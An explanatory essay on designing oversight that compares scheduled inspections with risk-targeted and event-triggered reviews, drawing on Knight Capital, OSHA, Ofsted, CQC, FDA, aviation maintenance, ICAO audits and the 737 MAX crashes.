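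The fault was years old. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router still contained old code, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to Power Peg when an order had been filled, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. The new code also reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the server the technician missed, any order with that setting would start the old code, which no longer stopped once an order was filled.

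At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

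Knight's system reported the problem by email, but the process stopped there because nobody had the job of triage. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. This may be a little easier to see in hindsight. The SEC didn't state in its order how many similar messages arrived on ordinary mornings, and if there were dozens every day, staff would also have needed a way to recognise the ones that mattered.

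Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to an automatic control, so passing it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

People had now noticed the problem, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so switching the router off, even after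 some delay, would have saved more than finding the cause quickly.

Routine review had not found these weaknesses either. The SEC's rules required Knight to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify each year that they complied. Knight's first assessment, in 2011, mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither it nor the later reviews examined what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. They also had to spend much of their time correcting an incomplete description of the firm's systems. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that it didn't state that the controls complied.

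Knight had another, earlier chance to review its systems in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check to its procedure for such tests, but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised the firm for acting only to prevent the exact same problem from happening again.

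Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. More frequent reviews of the same kind would probably not have helped, because they began with the controls Knight already had. A reviewer would have had a much better chance of finding the problem by starting with an error message and asking who would read it and what that person could switch off.

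## What happens when risk targeting replaces the schedule

An overseer without enough staff to visit everyone on schedule can visit everyone less often, as US bank supervisors have done with small banks, or visit some places more often than others. *Risk targeting* means using data or judgement about risk, instead of a rota, to choose whom to inspect.

The argument for risk targeting is that inspecting a dangerous site may prevent an injury, while inspecting a well-run one mostly confirms that it is well run. Targeting can also be hard to avoid when there are too many sites to visit in turn. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee millions of workplaces, and even if they inspected 1% of them each year, a full rotation would take a century.

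The case against it concerns the data. A site's record describes its past, and a site that nobody visits adds nothing to its record.

### How a record stops updating

Suppose the bank's lending program serves four regions, and an auditor has time to redo the decisions in 400 files each year. In the first year she draws 100 files from each region and finds 8 wrong decisions in the north and 4 in each of the others, or 20 in all. The next year she takes all 400 files from the north and finds 32 wrong decisions, which is 60% more for the same amount of work.

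Then an update raises the error rate in the south from 4% to 12%. Four hundred files from the south would now contain 48 errors, but she doesn't open any of them, and her records still show 4%. She finds another 32 errors in the north, which seems to confirm her choice. Based on her own data, she would start looking elsewhere only if the north's error rate fell below 4%.

Most regulators get some information from sources other than visits, such as accident reports, exam results or complaints, and they keep getting it from places they don't visit. How well targeting works depends largely on how good that information is and who supplies it.

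### Factories in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence for letting inspectors choose comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a group of factories, but the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of using its own judgement.

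Factories that received the extra random visits complied with pollution limits only slightly more than the others. These visits also found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself.

This result could mean that inspections don't work, or that these inspections went to the wrong factories. To tell which, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each factory pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. The model, estimated from the experiment, indicates that the regulator targets aggressively. Half of the factories get less than one discretionary visit a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, the regulator's chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

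The small effect of the extra visits is an experimental result, but the threefold advantage depends on the model. That advantage is still large for a regulator that, according to the same study, had poor information about pollution. The study also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The comparison counts only the pollution that visits prevent. Random visits also help the regulator learn whether it is right to neglect the factories it neglects, and the threefold figure leaves out that benefit. So the experiment is a strong argument against choosing most visits at random, but a weak one against choosing a few that way.

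### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

OSHA's main targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014, chose workplaces to inspect partly by injury rate and partly at random. The online appendix to Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* describes how it worked. Each year OSHA asked between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in dangerous industries how many injuries they had in the previous calendar year. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. If a local office didn't have the staff to inspect its whole primary list, software picked workplaces from it at random. Offices that finished the primary list moved on to the secondary list and used the same method.

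The 2008 list relied on a 2007 survey of injuries in 2006, so an inspector could arrive because of accidents that had happened two years earlier.

The lottery let researchers compare workplaces that the software had picked with similar ones it had not. Johnson and colleagues found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% drop, which is close to the earlier result from California. They then used machine learning in two ways to identify which workplaces OSHA should have picked. One method chose those with the most predicted injuries, and the other chose those where a visit would prevent the most injuries. The two selections can differ because some dangerous workplaces change little after a visit.

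Either method could have prevented up to about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in social benefits over a decade. The advantage remained when the researchers trained their models on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and tested them on later lists, so OSHA could have used the method with the data it had at the time.

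These are estimates of what a different policy would have done, and OSHA has not tested that policy in an experiment. The models were also trained on data from workplaces that were already on the lists because they had reported many injuries. They provide much less evidence about workplaces that reported few injuries, or about those with fewer than 40 employees, which the survey left out.

All these estimates depend on the lottery, so a regulator that wants to improve its targeting has a reason to keep some randomness in it.

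Employers supply the injury figures, so an employer who wants to stay off the list can underreport them. A comment published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully and misses firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reporting.

OSHA had two defences. It audited a random sample of the survey responses against the injury logs that employers must keep, and heavily fined employers whose answers were wrong. Each year it also included on the target list some workplaces that had not replied or had reported very low injury rates. Johnson and colleagues cite audits that found little misreporting. But those audits compare an employer's records with each other, so they can't detect an injury that a worker never mentioned to the employer.

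### England's "outstanding" schools

In 2012 Michael Gove, the UK education secretary, exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine visits by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, to free them from the "burden" of inspection, according to Schools Week's *Four in five outstanding schools lose top Ofsted grade*. Outstanding was the highest of the four grades Ofsted then gave schools, above good, requires improvement and inadequate.

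Ofsted could still inspect an exempt school if a risk assessment raised concerns, based on exam results, staffing data and complaints, or if the school changed significantly, for example by taking on another age group. In 2018/19 it inspected 11% of exempt schools. But many schools left local authority control and became academies, which are legally new schools, and an academy inherited its predecessor's exemption. A school could therefore change its legal status, its head and its governors without an inspection.

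According to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022), about 1,400 of the 3,900 schools that were outstanding in 2012 were not inspected at any point in the eight-year exemption. When the exemption ended in November 2020, 43% of the schools then exempt had not had a graded inspection for at least ten years.

Ofsted resumed routine inspections in September 2021. In the first school year, it carried out 371 graded inspections of schools that had been exempt. On average, their last one had been more than 13 years earlier. Ofsted had assessed their risk many times but had never found enough cause for concern in the data to visit.

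| Grade after inspection | Exempt schools inspected over a concern or major change, 2012 to 2020 | Formerly exempt schools inspected in 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 29% | 17% |
| Good | 51% | 62% |
| Requires improvement or inadequate | 20% | 21% |

About one in five schools fell below "good", both among those the risk assessments had picked out and among those they had passed over. If the assessments had separated weak schools from strong ones, the schools passed over should have done much better.

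The comparison is rough, because inspectors visited the two groups in different years and under different rules, and some of the earlier visits were not full inspections. It also doesn't show how many schools got worse during the exemption.

Part of the difficulty is that Ofsted went first to the schools that had waited longest, which had had the most time to change. The share of outstanding schools that kept the top grade rose from 16% in 2021/22 to 21% the next year and 39% the year after, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024). Those figures cover all outstanding schools that had graded inspections, including a few types that were never exempt. Among the formerly exempt schools alone, 30% kept the grade over the three years.

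The order may not explain the whole rise. Whittaker's *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* reports other explanations. Some school leaders said the first inspections made too little allowance for the pandemic. A former inspector thought inspectors had become gentler after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to the death of Ruth Perry, a head teacher. Ofsted said there was no clear reason, but that its briefings for outstanding schools might have helped.

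The standard had also changed. In 2019 Ofsted introduced a new inspection framework that put more weight on the curriculum and made the top grade harder to get. Of the schools still exempt in 2020, 82% had not had a graded inspection under either this framework or the one before it. For about a fifth, the most recent inspection had been a shorter, lighter one. A school could therefore lose its grade in 2021 without having got any worse, or because of a decline ten years earlier under another head.

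The top grade becoming harder to earn doesn't so easily explain why schools fell two grades or more. Among the formerly exempt primary schools that Ofsted inspected in 2021/22, 21% fell below "good", compared with 10% of all primary schools at their latest inspection. Among secondary schools, the figures were 21% and 20%. By this measure, a secondary school with a very old top grade was about as likely to be below "good" as secondary schools in general.

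Comparing schools within one year also helps, because it removes most of the change in standards. In 2023/24 Ofsted made shorter, ungraded visits to outstanding schools, most of which had earned the grade since 2015. At 38% of the formerly exempt schools and 26% of the others, inspectors doubted that the school would keep its grade. The others included nurseries and special schools, so the 12-point gap does not cleanly measure the exemption's effect. But it suggests a much smaller effect than the headline figure that more than four in five schools lost the top grade.

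Amanda Spielman, then the chief inspector, said the results "show that removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better". The results show that many schools no longer merited their outstanding grades and that the risk assessments had not revealed this, but they can't show how much of the decline regular visits would have prevented.

The Department for Education also had to give Ofsted extra money later to catch up on some of the inspections it had missed, including those missed in the pandemic. By August 2025 inspectors had visited every school that was open in April 2021, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2025).

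### Risk scores for English hospitals

Hospitals produce far more data than schools, so risk scores should work better there. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England, and in 2016 it had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 providers. In 2013 it introduced a tool called Intelligent Monitoring, which rated each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. The tool gave each trust 0, 1 or 2 points on each indicator, added up the points with equal weight, and divided the sum by the highest possible total.

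*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections by large teams of specialists. The inspections began an average of 77 days after the CQC published the scores. The CQC sorted trusts into six risk bands and had treated the top three as high risk in its own assessment of the tool.

| Risk band | Trusts inspected | Rated "requires improvement" or "inadequate" | Rated "inadequate" |
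|---|---|---|---|
| Top three bands | 50 | 39 (78%) | – |
| Bottom three bands | 53 | 43 (81%) | – |
| Top band only | 27 | – | 6 (22%) |
| All other bands | 76 | – | 7 (9%) |

The trusts that the tool rated low-risk were slightly more likely to do badly. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the CQC could not use the tool to decide which trusts to inspect.

The result is a little more favourable for the worst trusts. The top band of 27 trusts contained six of the 13 inadequate ones, while a random choice of 27 would have contained three or four on average. This difference was significant only at the 10% level and was the best result from several ways of dividing the bands, though it is roughly what we would expect from a weak but useful signal. A regulator that inspected only the top band would still have missed seven of the 13.

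Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the scores failed. Weighting all the indicators equally may have hidden the few that matter, or figures for a whole trust may have concealed one bad ward. The inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, or may have measured something that the indicators don't. The CQC may also have used other information to bring some inspections forward, which could have made the tool look better or worse than it was.

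The researchers could test the tool because the CQC had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016, whatever its score. If the CQC had inspected only trusts in the three highest-risk bands, it would have found serious weaknesses in 78% of them and could easily have concluded that the tool worked. It learned that low-risk trusts were no better only because it inspected them too.

Targeting also helped little when about 80% of trusts were rated below "good", because almost any inspection would find problems. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that the CQC should keep inspecting every trust in turn or choose trusts at random, even if budget cuts meant longer gaps between inspections.

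The CQC instead replaced the tool with a new one. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* quotes a CQC statement saying that it had looked for the indicators and combinations most strongly related to inspection ratings. Griffiths and Leaver (2017) proposed patients' feedback as another signal, which has the advantage of being available for hospitals that no inspector has visited.

A model fitted to ratings needs new ratings to stay accurate, and these became scarcer. In May 2024 the government asked Penelope Dash, a doctor, to review the CQC. *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024) covers ten years of the CQC's records. Dash's interim report that July estimated that about one in five of the places the CQC could inspect had never been rated. There were still far fewer inspections than before the pandemic, and one NHS hospital's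 rating was about ten years old.

Targeting did not cause all of this backlog. The pandemic stopped routine visits, and the CQC then had trouble with a new assessment method and new computer systems. But a regulator with few recent inspections has to rely more on its risk scores and has little recent evidence to check them against.

### Drug factories

The US move to risk targeting for drug factories has a better record, mainly because the old schedule covered only part of the industry. Until 2012, the law required the FDA to inspect each domestic drug factory at least every two years. It set no interval for foreign factories, although these made a large share of the drugs and ingredients Americans used. In 2010, GAO calculated that at the previous year's pace, the FDA would inspect each domestic factory about every two and a half years and each foreign one about every nine. It also found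 that the FDA may never have inspected 64% of the foreign factories on its list.

In 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a risk-based schedule for both domestic and foreign factories. The FDA must consider a factory's record of compliance and recalls, how risky its products are, and whether anyone has inspected it in the past four years. The FDA shifted many of its inspections to foreign factories. In 2016 GAO reported that the share of foreign factories that might never have been inspected had fallen to about 33%, or nearly 1,000 of roughly 3,000.

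Targeting was not the only reason for the improvement, since new fees from makers of generic drugs also paid for more inspections. A thousand factories without a known inspection is still a serious gap, because a risk model has no compliance record for any of them. The FDA responded with something close to a fixed schedule, planning to inspect all of these factories over three years, whatever their other risk factors.

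The contrast with the schools arises partly because, under the US law, a long gap since the last inspection is itself a reason for a visit, whereas an exempt school in England could be assessed as low risk year after year.

### How much to leave to the rota and the draw

None of these studies gives a minimum amount of untargeted review that would suit every overseer. The amount needed depends on what the overseer needs to notice, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate.

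The bank's auditor could keep 280 of her 400 files for the north and draw 40 from each of the other regions. While the south's error rate is still 4%, she finds about 27 errors a year instead of 32. When that rate rises to 12%, she should expect about five errors among the south's 40 files, up from one or two. If she investigates any region with four or more errors, she has a 72% chance of noticing the change in the first year. Each region that is still at 4% has a 7% to 8% chance of causing a false alarm.

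A reserve of 40 files for all three regions together would take less work to review but would be nearly useless for this purpose, because she would expect to find two or three errors instead of one or two and would probably dismiss the difference. The reserve has to include enough files from each group that the overseer wants to watch separately.

Checking whether a whole group still deserves its low-risk label takes fewer visits than checking every member. Ofsted made about 360 visits a year to exempt schools. Suppose it had used 40 of those visits each year to inspect a random sample of schools with no known concerns. If 5% of those schools had fallen below "good", the sample would have had an 87% chance of including at least one. If 21% had, as in the first inspections after the exemption, Ofsted would have found about eight a year. It could then have tightened its risk assessment years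 before 2020.

But a random sample of that size would have left most schools unvisited. Even a regulator that inspects a random 10% of its sites each year will have missed 35% of them after ten years. Regulators can use a random sample to estimate how the group is doing, but only a maximum interval between visits guarantees that someone eventually visits each site. Visiting the 1,400 schools that Ofsted missed would have taken about 175 more inspections a year over the eight years, an increase of nearly half. That would have been expensive, though shorter visits could have reduced the cost.

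A reasonable minimum is to review a small random sample of all sites every year, including those with perfect records, and to set a maximum interval between reviews with no exemptions. The test that Hirtle and Lopez applied to bank ratings can help set that interval because it shows when an old result has stopped being useful. Overseers can check the targeting data as OSHA does, by comparing a random sample of what sites report with the original records.

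Automation makes it easier to draw a random sample of decisions for review, since nobody has to travel to a file. It also creates a gap in the evidence that reviewers can't fill by reading more files. A bank learns whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. If the program wrongly refuses part-time workers, the bank can't discover the error from its repayment data. To find out, it would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the program had rejected, and accept some losses.

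## How aviation combines scheduled checks with event reports

Aviation combines routine and triggered reviews. Mechanics inspect aircraft on a schedule, crews report faults as they happen, and regulators both audit companies and investigate accidents. Maintenance offers the clearest lessons about how to divide work between the two types of review. Engineers found that one common kind of scheduled maintenance did little good, while another was essential.

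### Why airlines stopped overhauling everything by age

Airlines once assumed that every part of an aircraft wore out, so they took equipment apart and rebuilt it at a fixed age. Regulators were cautious about changing these age limits. At one point the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let airlines extend the interval between engine overhauls by at most 100 hours at a time, with at least three months between extensions.

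As intervals grew, United Airlines checked whether its equipment was becoming less reliable. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a study by two of the airline's maintenance specialists for the US Department of Defense, reported the results. For each type of item, the airline had worked out how the chance of failing in the next stretch of use changed with age, for units that had lasted that long. The items followed six patterns, three of which appear together in the last row here:

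| Chance of failure as the item ages | Share of items | Does an age limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| High at first, then low, then rising steeply (the "bathtub curve") | 4% | It can |
| Constant or slowly rising, then rising steeply | 2% | It can |
| Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | Rarely |
| No wear-out stage at all | 89% | No |

Most of the items that wore out were simple, such as tyres and brake pads. A complex item can fail in many ways, each typically at a different age, so its overall failure rate stays fairly level. Many complex items, including much electronic equipment, are most likely to fail just after installation. Overhauling one of these puts it back in that early period and can increase the number of failures.

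Even where an age limit prevents failures, it may not be worth its cost. Without a limit, one type of turbine engine at United failed about 552 times per million hours of operation. With an overhaul at 2,000 hours, failures would fall to 416, but the airline would also have to overhaul 302 engines that had not failed, so the workshop would handle 718 engines instead of 552. On workshop costs alone, the limit would save money only if a scheduled overhaul cost less than 45% as much as repairing a failed engine.

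The percentages describe one airline's aircraft parts and don't carry over to software. But the warning about disturbing equipment that works probably applies to software too, because every update carries risk. A rule that the bank must rebuild its lending program every two years, whatever its condition, could cause more faults than it prevents.

### Acting on condition

Nowlan and Heap preferred "on-condition maintenance", in which a mechanic inspects the item at regular intervals and repairs or removes it only if there is a sign that it will soon fail. The inspection is still a routine review, and only the repair or removal depends on a trigger.

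One engine had bolts that sometimes broke and stayed trapped inside. A mechanic slowly turned the fan by hand, listened at the back of the engine and counted the rattles. With three broken bolts or fewer, the engine could stay in service. With four or more, someone had to look inside it within 75 hours, using a viewing instrument called a borescope.

The interval can also depend on what the last inspection found. Mechanics first examined certain vanes in the Boeing 747's engines after 600 hours. If hot gas had burned a hole no larger than half an inch by half an inch, they inspected the vanes again after another 600 hours. A hole of up to three quarters of an inch reduced the interval to 200 hours, and one of up to an inch reduced it to 75. If the damage exceeded the limits, they had to remove the engine. A bank could similarly schedule the next audit of its lending program a year after a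 clean result and a month after a doubtful one.

According to Nowlan and Heap, on-condition maintenance works only if inspectors can detect that an item is weakening, define how much weakening calls for action, and count on a reasonably consistent time between that point and failure. Suppose a crack takes 1,000 hours to grow from visible to dangerous. Inspections every 500 hours give mechanics about two chances to find it, while inspections every 2,000 hours would miss half of such cracks.

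A lending program that slowly becomes less accurate may give this kind of warning, but a bad update makes a sound program faulty in one step. Even very frequent inspections can't catch the problem while it develops, so the bank has to test the update before installing it and check for damage soon afterwards.

If a failure can't endanger anyone and the crew will notice it at once, the cheapest policy is often to do nothing until it happens. Waiting for an alarm is then a deliberate choice, and it works only if someone is there to notice it.

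### Devices that fail while idle

Backup and warning devices can fail without anyone noticing. A fire detector that breaks on Monday may go unnoticed until there is a fire on Friday. Nowlan and Heap called this a hidden failure, and it is the case in which they insisted on scheduled work. If no other maintenance task can protect the device, mechanics must test it at intervals to find out whether it has already failed. Some devices, such as the engine fire-warning system, are so important that they are tested before every flight.

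A simple rule gives the interval for less urgent cases. Suppose a device lasts *M* years on average before it fails, and someone tests it every *T* years, where *T* is much shorter than *M*. The chance that it fails between two tests is about *T*/*M*, and a failure then lasts half the interval on average, as in the formula for routine reviews. The share of time for which it is out of order is therefore about

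*T*/(2*M*).

The equipment supplier Tractian's *Failure Finding Interval (FFI)* rearranges the same rule to calculate the interval between checks, which is twice the mean time between failures multiplied by the share of time the owner will accept the device being out of action. If a device fails once in ten years on average and the owner accepts 1%, the interval is 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

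| Acceptable share of time out of order | Device fails every 10 years | Device fails every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Test once a year | Test every 10 weeks |
| 1% | Test every 10 weeks | Test every 2 weeks |
| 0.1% | Test once a week | Test every day and a half |

The half-interval assumption is an approximation. Schneeweiss (1976) investigated its precision in *On the Mean Duration of Hidden Faults in Periodically Checked Systems*. For a device with a constant failure rate, the assumption errs on the safe side by slightly overestimating how much of the time the device is out of order. In one of Nowlan and Heap's examples, a device fails every 2,000 hours on average and mechanics test it every 500 hours. The assumption gives a figure of 12.5% of the time, while an exact calculation gives 11.5%.

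Testing can also do harm, which the rule leaves out. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a test can break the device, plant a defect that causes a later failure, or end with someone reconnecting the device wrongly. Technicians also sometimes test the wrong component. If one test in 200 leaves the device broken until the next test, that adds 0.5% to the time out of order, and testing more often cannot reduce this share. To stay within 1% overall, the owner would have to test every five weeks instead of every ten.

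US law now contains a version of this reasoning. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, requires designers of new airliners to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical, or else keep them from lasting long. The strictest part covers disasters caused by two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The designer must show that adding another safeguard is impractical and that the disaster remains unlikely even after one hidden failure. The combined probability of the hidden failures must also be no more than 1 in 1,000. By the *T*/(2*M*) rule, a single backup that fails every ten years would need weekly testing to meet that limit.

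Manufacturers already recommended such tests, but the FAA noted that its earlier regulations did not require them for these failures. The scheduled checks that a design depends on are now a mandatory part of its maintenance instructions. A designer can also make a test unnecessary by adding an instrument that shows the crew when the backup has failed, although the instrument can fail too.

### Testing alarms and complaint lines

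Alarms on automated systems are idle devices in this sense. Suppose, as before, that the bank's lending program develops a silent fault once every two years and that its alarm on approval rates fails once every five. If the bank tests the alarm yearly, the alarm will be out of order about 10% of the time, and a fault will occur while it is out of order about once in 20 years. If the bank tests it every ten weeks, it will be out of order 2% of the time, and a fault will go undetected for this reason about once a century.

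This calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated. If the update that makes the program misjudge applicants also changes the format of the data the alarm reads, both will fail on the same day. The bank should therefore test the alarm after every update as well as on schedule.

Incident channels can also fail. A web form may stop sending its messages, or the person who reads them may leave. Where reports are common, silence suggests a fault. A working complaints line that averages three calls a month has only about a 5% chance of getting none in a given month. But a working whistleblowing line that averages one report a year has a 37% chance of getting none in a given year, so the bank can learn almost nothing from an empty inbox about whether the line works.

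The remedy is to send a test report and follow it through every step, not just the first. At Knight Capital, a test of the email server alone would have passed.

### Auditing the countries that oversee airlines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits national regulators to check whether each country can oversee its own aviation. Its auditors use a standard list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily.

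From 2005 to 2010, ICAO audited states on a fixed six-year cycle, carrying out about 40 audits a year and requiring every state to host at least one. In 2007, the assembly of member states praised the programme but judged six years too long to wait between audits (ICAO Journal, 2010).

In January 2013, ICAO replaced its audit rota with what it calls continuous monitoring, which combines off-site monitoring with risk targeting. States report their progress through an online system, and ICAO chooses which states to audit based on their earlier results, air traffic and progress in correcting problems. It can also send a smaller mission to confirm corrections, or check documents from its headquarters if it only needs to know whether a law or procedure exists.

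The new approach did not bring more frequent visits. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* counts 159 states that had received at least one activity under it by the end of 2024. The other 34 had received none after more than a decade. From 2022 to 2024 ICAO made about 45 audits, roughly as many as it had made in one year under the fixed cycle. The pandemic interrupted the programme, and ICAO relies partly on experts lent by states. ICAO also postponed ten activities in those years because the states due for a visit asked it to.

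States' average score rose from 62.5% to 68.7% between 2014 and 2024. Among 89 repeat audits, scores rose in 50, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this net improvement as a sign that its audits help. The results also suggest that an old audit was a poor guide to a state's present condition, as old bank ratings were, because scores moved up or down by an average of about 18 points between one audit and the next.

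Both readings need caution. ICAO did not pick states for repeat audits at random, its questions changed over the period, and a state with an unusually bad result would probably do better next time anyway. ICAO links the programme to the long-term fall in fatal accidents, but it acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures also contributed.

States improved most on formal requirements. Scores for staff qualifications rose by almost 15 points and those for primary legislation by more than four. The score for continuing surveillance rose by between four and five points, to 63%, and that for resolving known safety problems by only two, to 57%. More than half of states had yet to set up an accident and incident database that would let them analyse safety problems properly. A country without one can hardly use incidents to trigger reviews, and ICAO can't make up for the missing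 data by monitoring that country from a distance.

A group of experts said in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* that the audit programme can measure a state's ability only if its questions are focused, balanced and comprehensive. A new edition of the questions, which applies to audits that began after 1 July 2025, deals more with how well states' safety programmes perform and less with whether they exist.

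### Longer cycles and reports without punishment

European Union rules make the interval between reviews depend on the airline's record. The national authority must normally complete a full round of audits and inspections of each airline every 24 months. It can extend the cycle to 36 months if, over the previous 24 months, the airline has managed its risks well, kept control of changes, corrected its problems on time and had no findings of the most serious kind. It can extend the cycle further, to a maximum of 48 months, if the airline also reports continuously to the authority on its own safety performance. If performance declines, the authority shortens the cycle.

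This resembles the exemption for England's outstanding schools, but it limits the time between inspections. A fault that only an inspector would find lasts 12 months on average under the normal cycle and 24 under the longest one, but it can't last ten years. The reporting condition also helps, but only if the airline knows about its problems.

The FAA also directs its inspectors towards the airlines and activities that seem riskiest, and it collects voluntary reports. Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not if it involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes the names before others see the report. It also has no power to punish anyone, which addresses the fear that stops many people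 from reporting.

Such reports reveal near misses that no inspector would witness, but like reports on medical devices, they can't show how common a problem is. They also have to be analysed. In 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general examined a similar programme run by airlines, unions and the FAA, and found that the FAA had no adequate way to analyse the reports for national trends.

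### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The accidents killed 189 and 157 people, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Flight-control software called MCAS played a key part in both. It was meant to push the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. When the sensor was wrong, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly.

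The first crash was therefore a trigger for reviewing an automated system, and the FAA had a little over four months to act on it. The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020. Democratic staff wrote it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, and it harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but it draws on internal documents and interviews.

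| Date | What the FAA did or learned |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2018 | It issues an emergency directive telling pilots which existing procedure to use, without mentioning MCAS |
| December 2018 | Its risk analysis predicts more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's life without a repair |
| 17 December 2018 | Boeing shows it several gaps in the original safety assessment, but says that none broke the rules |
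| Early February 2019 | Its own review finds no breach of the rules either |
| 14 February 2019 | A senior official describes the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off" |
| March 2019 | After the second crash, it grounds the aircraft |

The FAA acted quickly at first, issuing its directive nine days after the crash. Its officials had already decided that the software needed a redesign. But the agency removed a mention of MCAS from a draft of the directive, later explaining that the name might confuse pilots in an emergency because it wasn't in their manuals. Under pressure from its customers, Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive, which was how most pilots first learned that it existed.

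The December analysis estimated the risk if the directive was in force but the software was not repaired. It predicted more than 15 crashes and 2,900 deaths over about 30 years with a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying until then.

A lifetime total is an awkward basis for that decision, which concerned only the next eight months. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At the rate Boeing was delivering, the fleet would have flown for roughly 260 aircraft-years before the repair, which gives about a 3% chance of another crash. If the estimate allowed for the fleet growing gradually to 4,800, the chance was nearer 5%. Either chance is already alarming for an accident that would kill everyone on board.

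They also depended on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly when MCAS misfired. If only 90 would, the chance of a crash before the repair was between 25% and 40%. A 2012 simulator test gave reason to doubt the assumption. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic, whereas FAA guidance assumed a reaction within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. But the FAA knew that the Lion Air crew had failed, and it could have asked how the risk of a crash would change if that crew was not exceptional.

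The reviews in December and February instead focused on whether Boeing had followed the rules. Boeing acknowledged in its presentation that engineers had left false readings from one sensor out of a key failure analysis, and that they had not repeated the analysis after making MCAS more powerful. It also said they had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded that none of this was a violation, and the FAA agreed. They may have been right, but an aircraft can comply with the rules and still be unsafe.

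It is also unclear whether the risk analysis reached the people with the authority to ground the fleet. It went to a review board at the FAA's Seattle office. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not say which senior leaders had known of it. While the review went on, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387 and increasing exposure to the fault.

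The FAA argued in its defence that pilots are part of the system and that the cause of the crash was not yet certain. The final Indonesian report took another year, and regulators can't ground every aircraft after every accident. But the agency's head later confirmed in writing that, after the crash, the FAA had known how a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The agency's choice was mainly between two temporary measures, relying on surprised pilots or keeping the aircraft on the ground.

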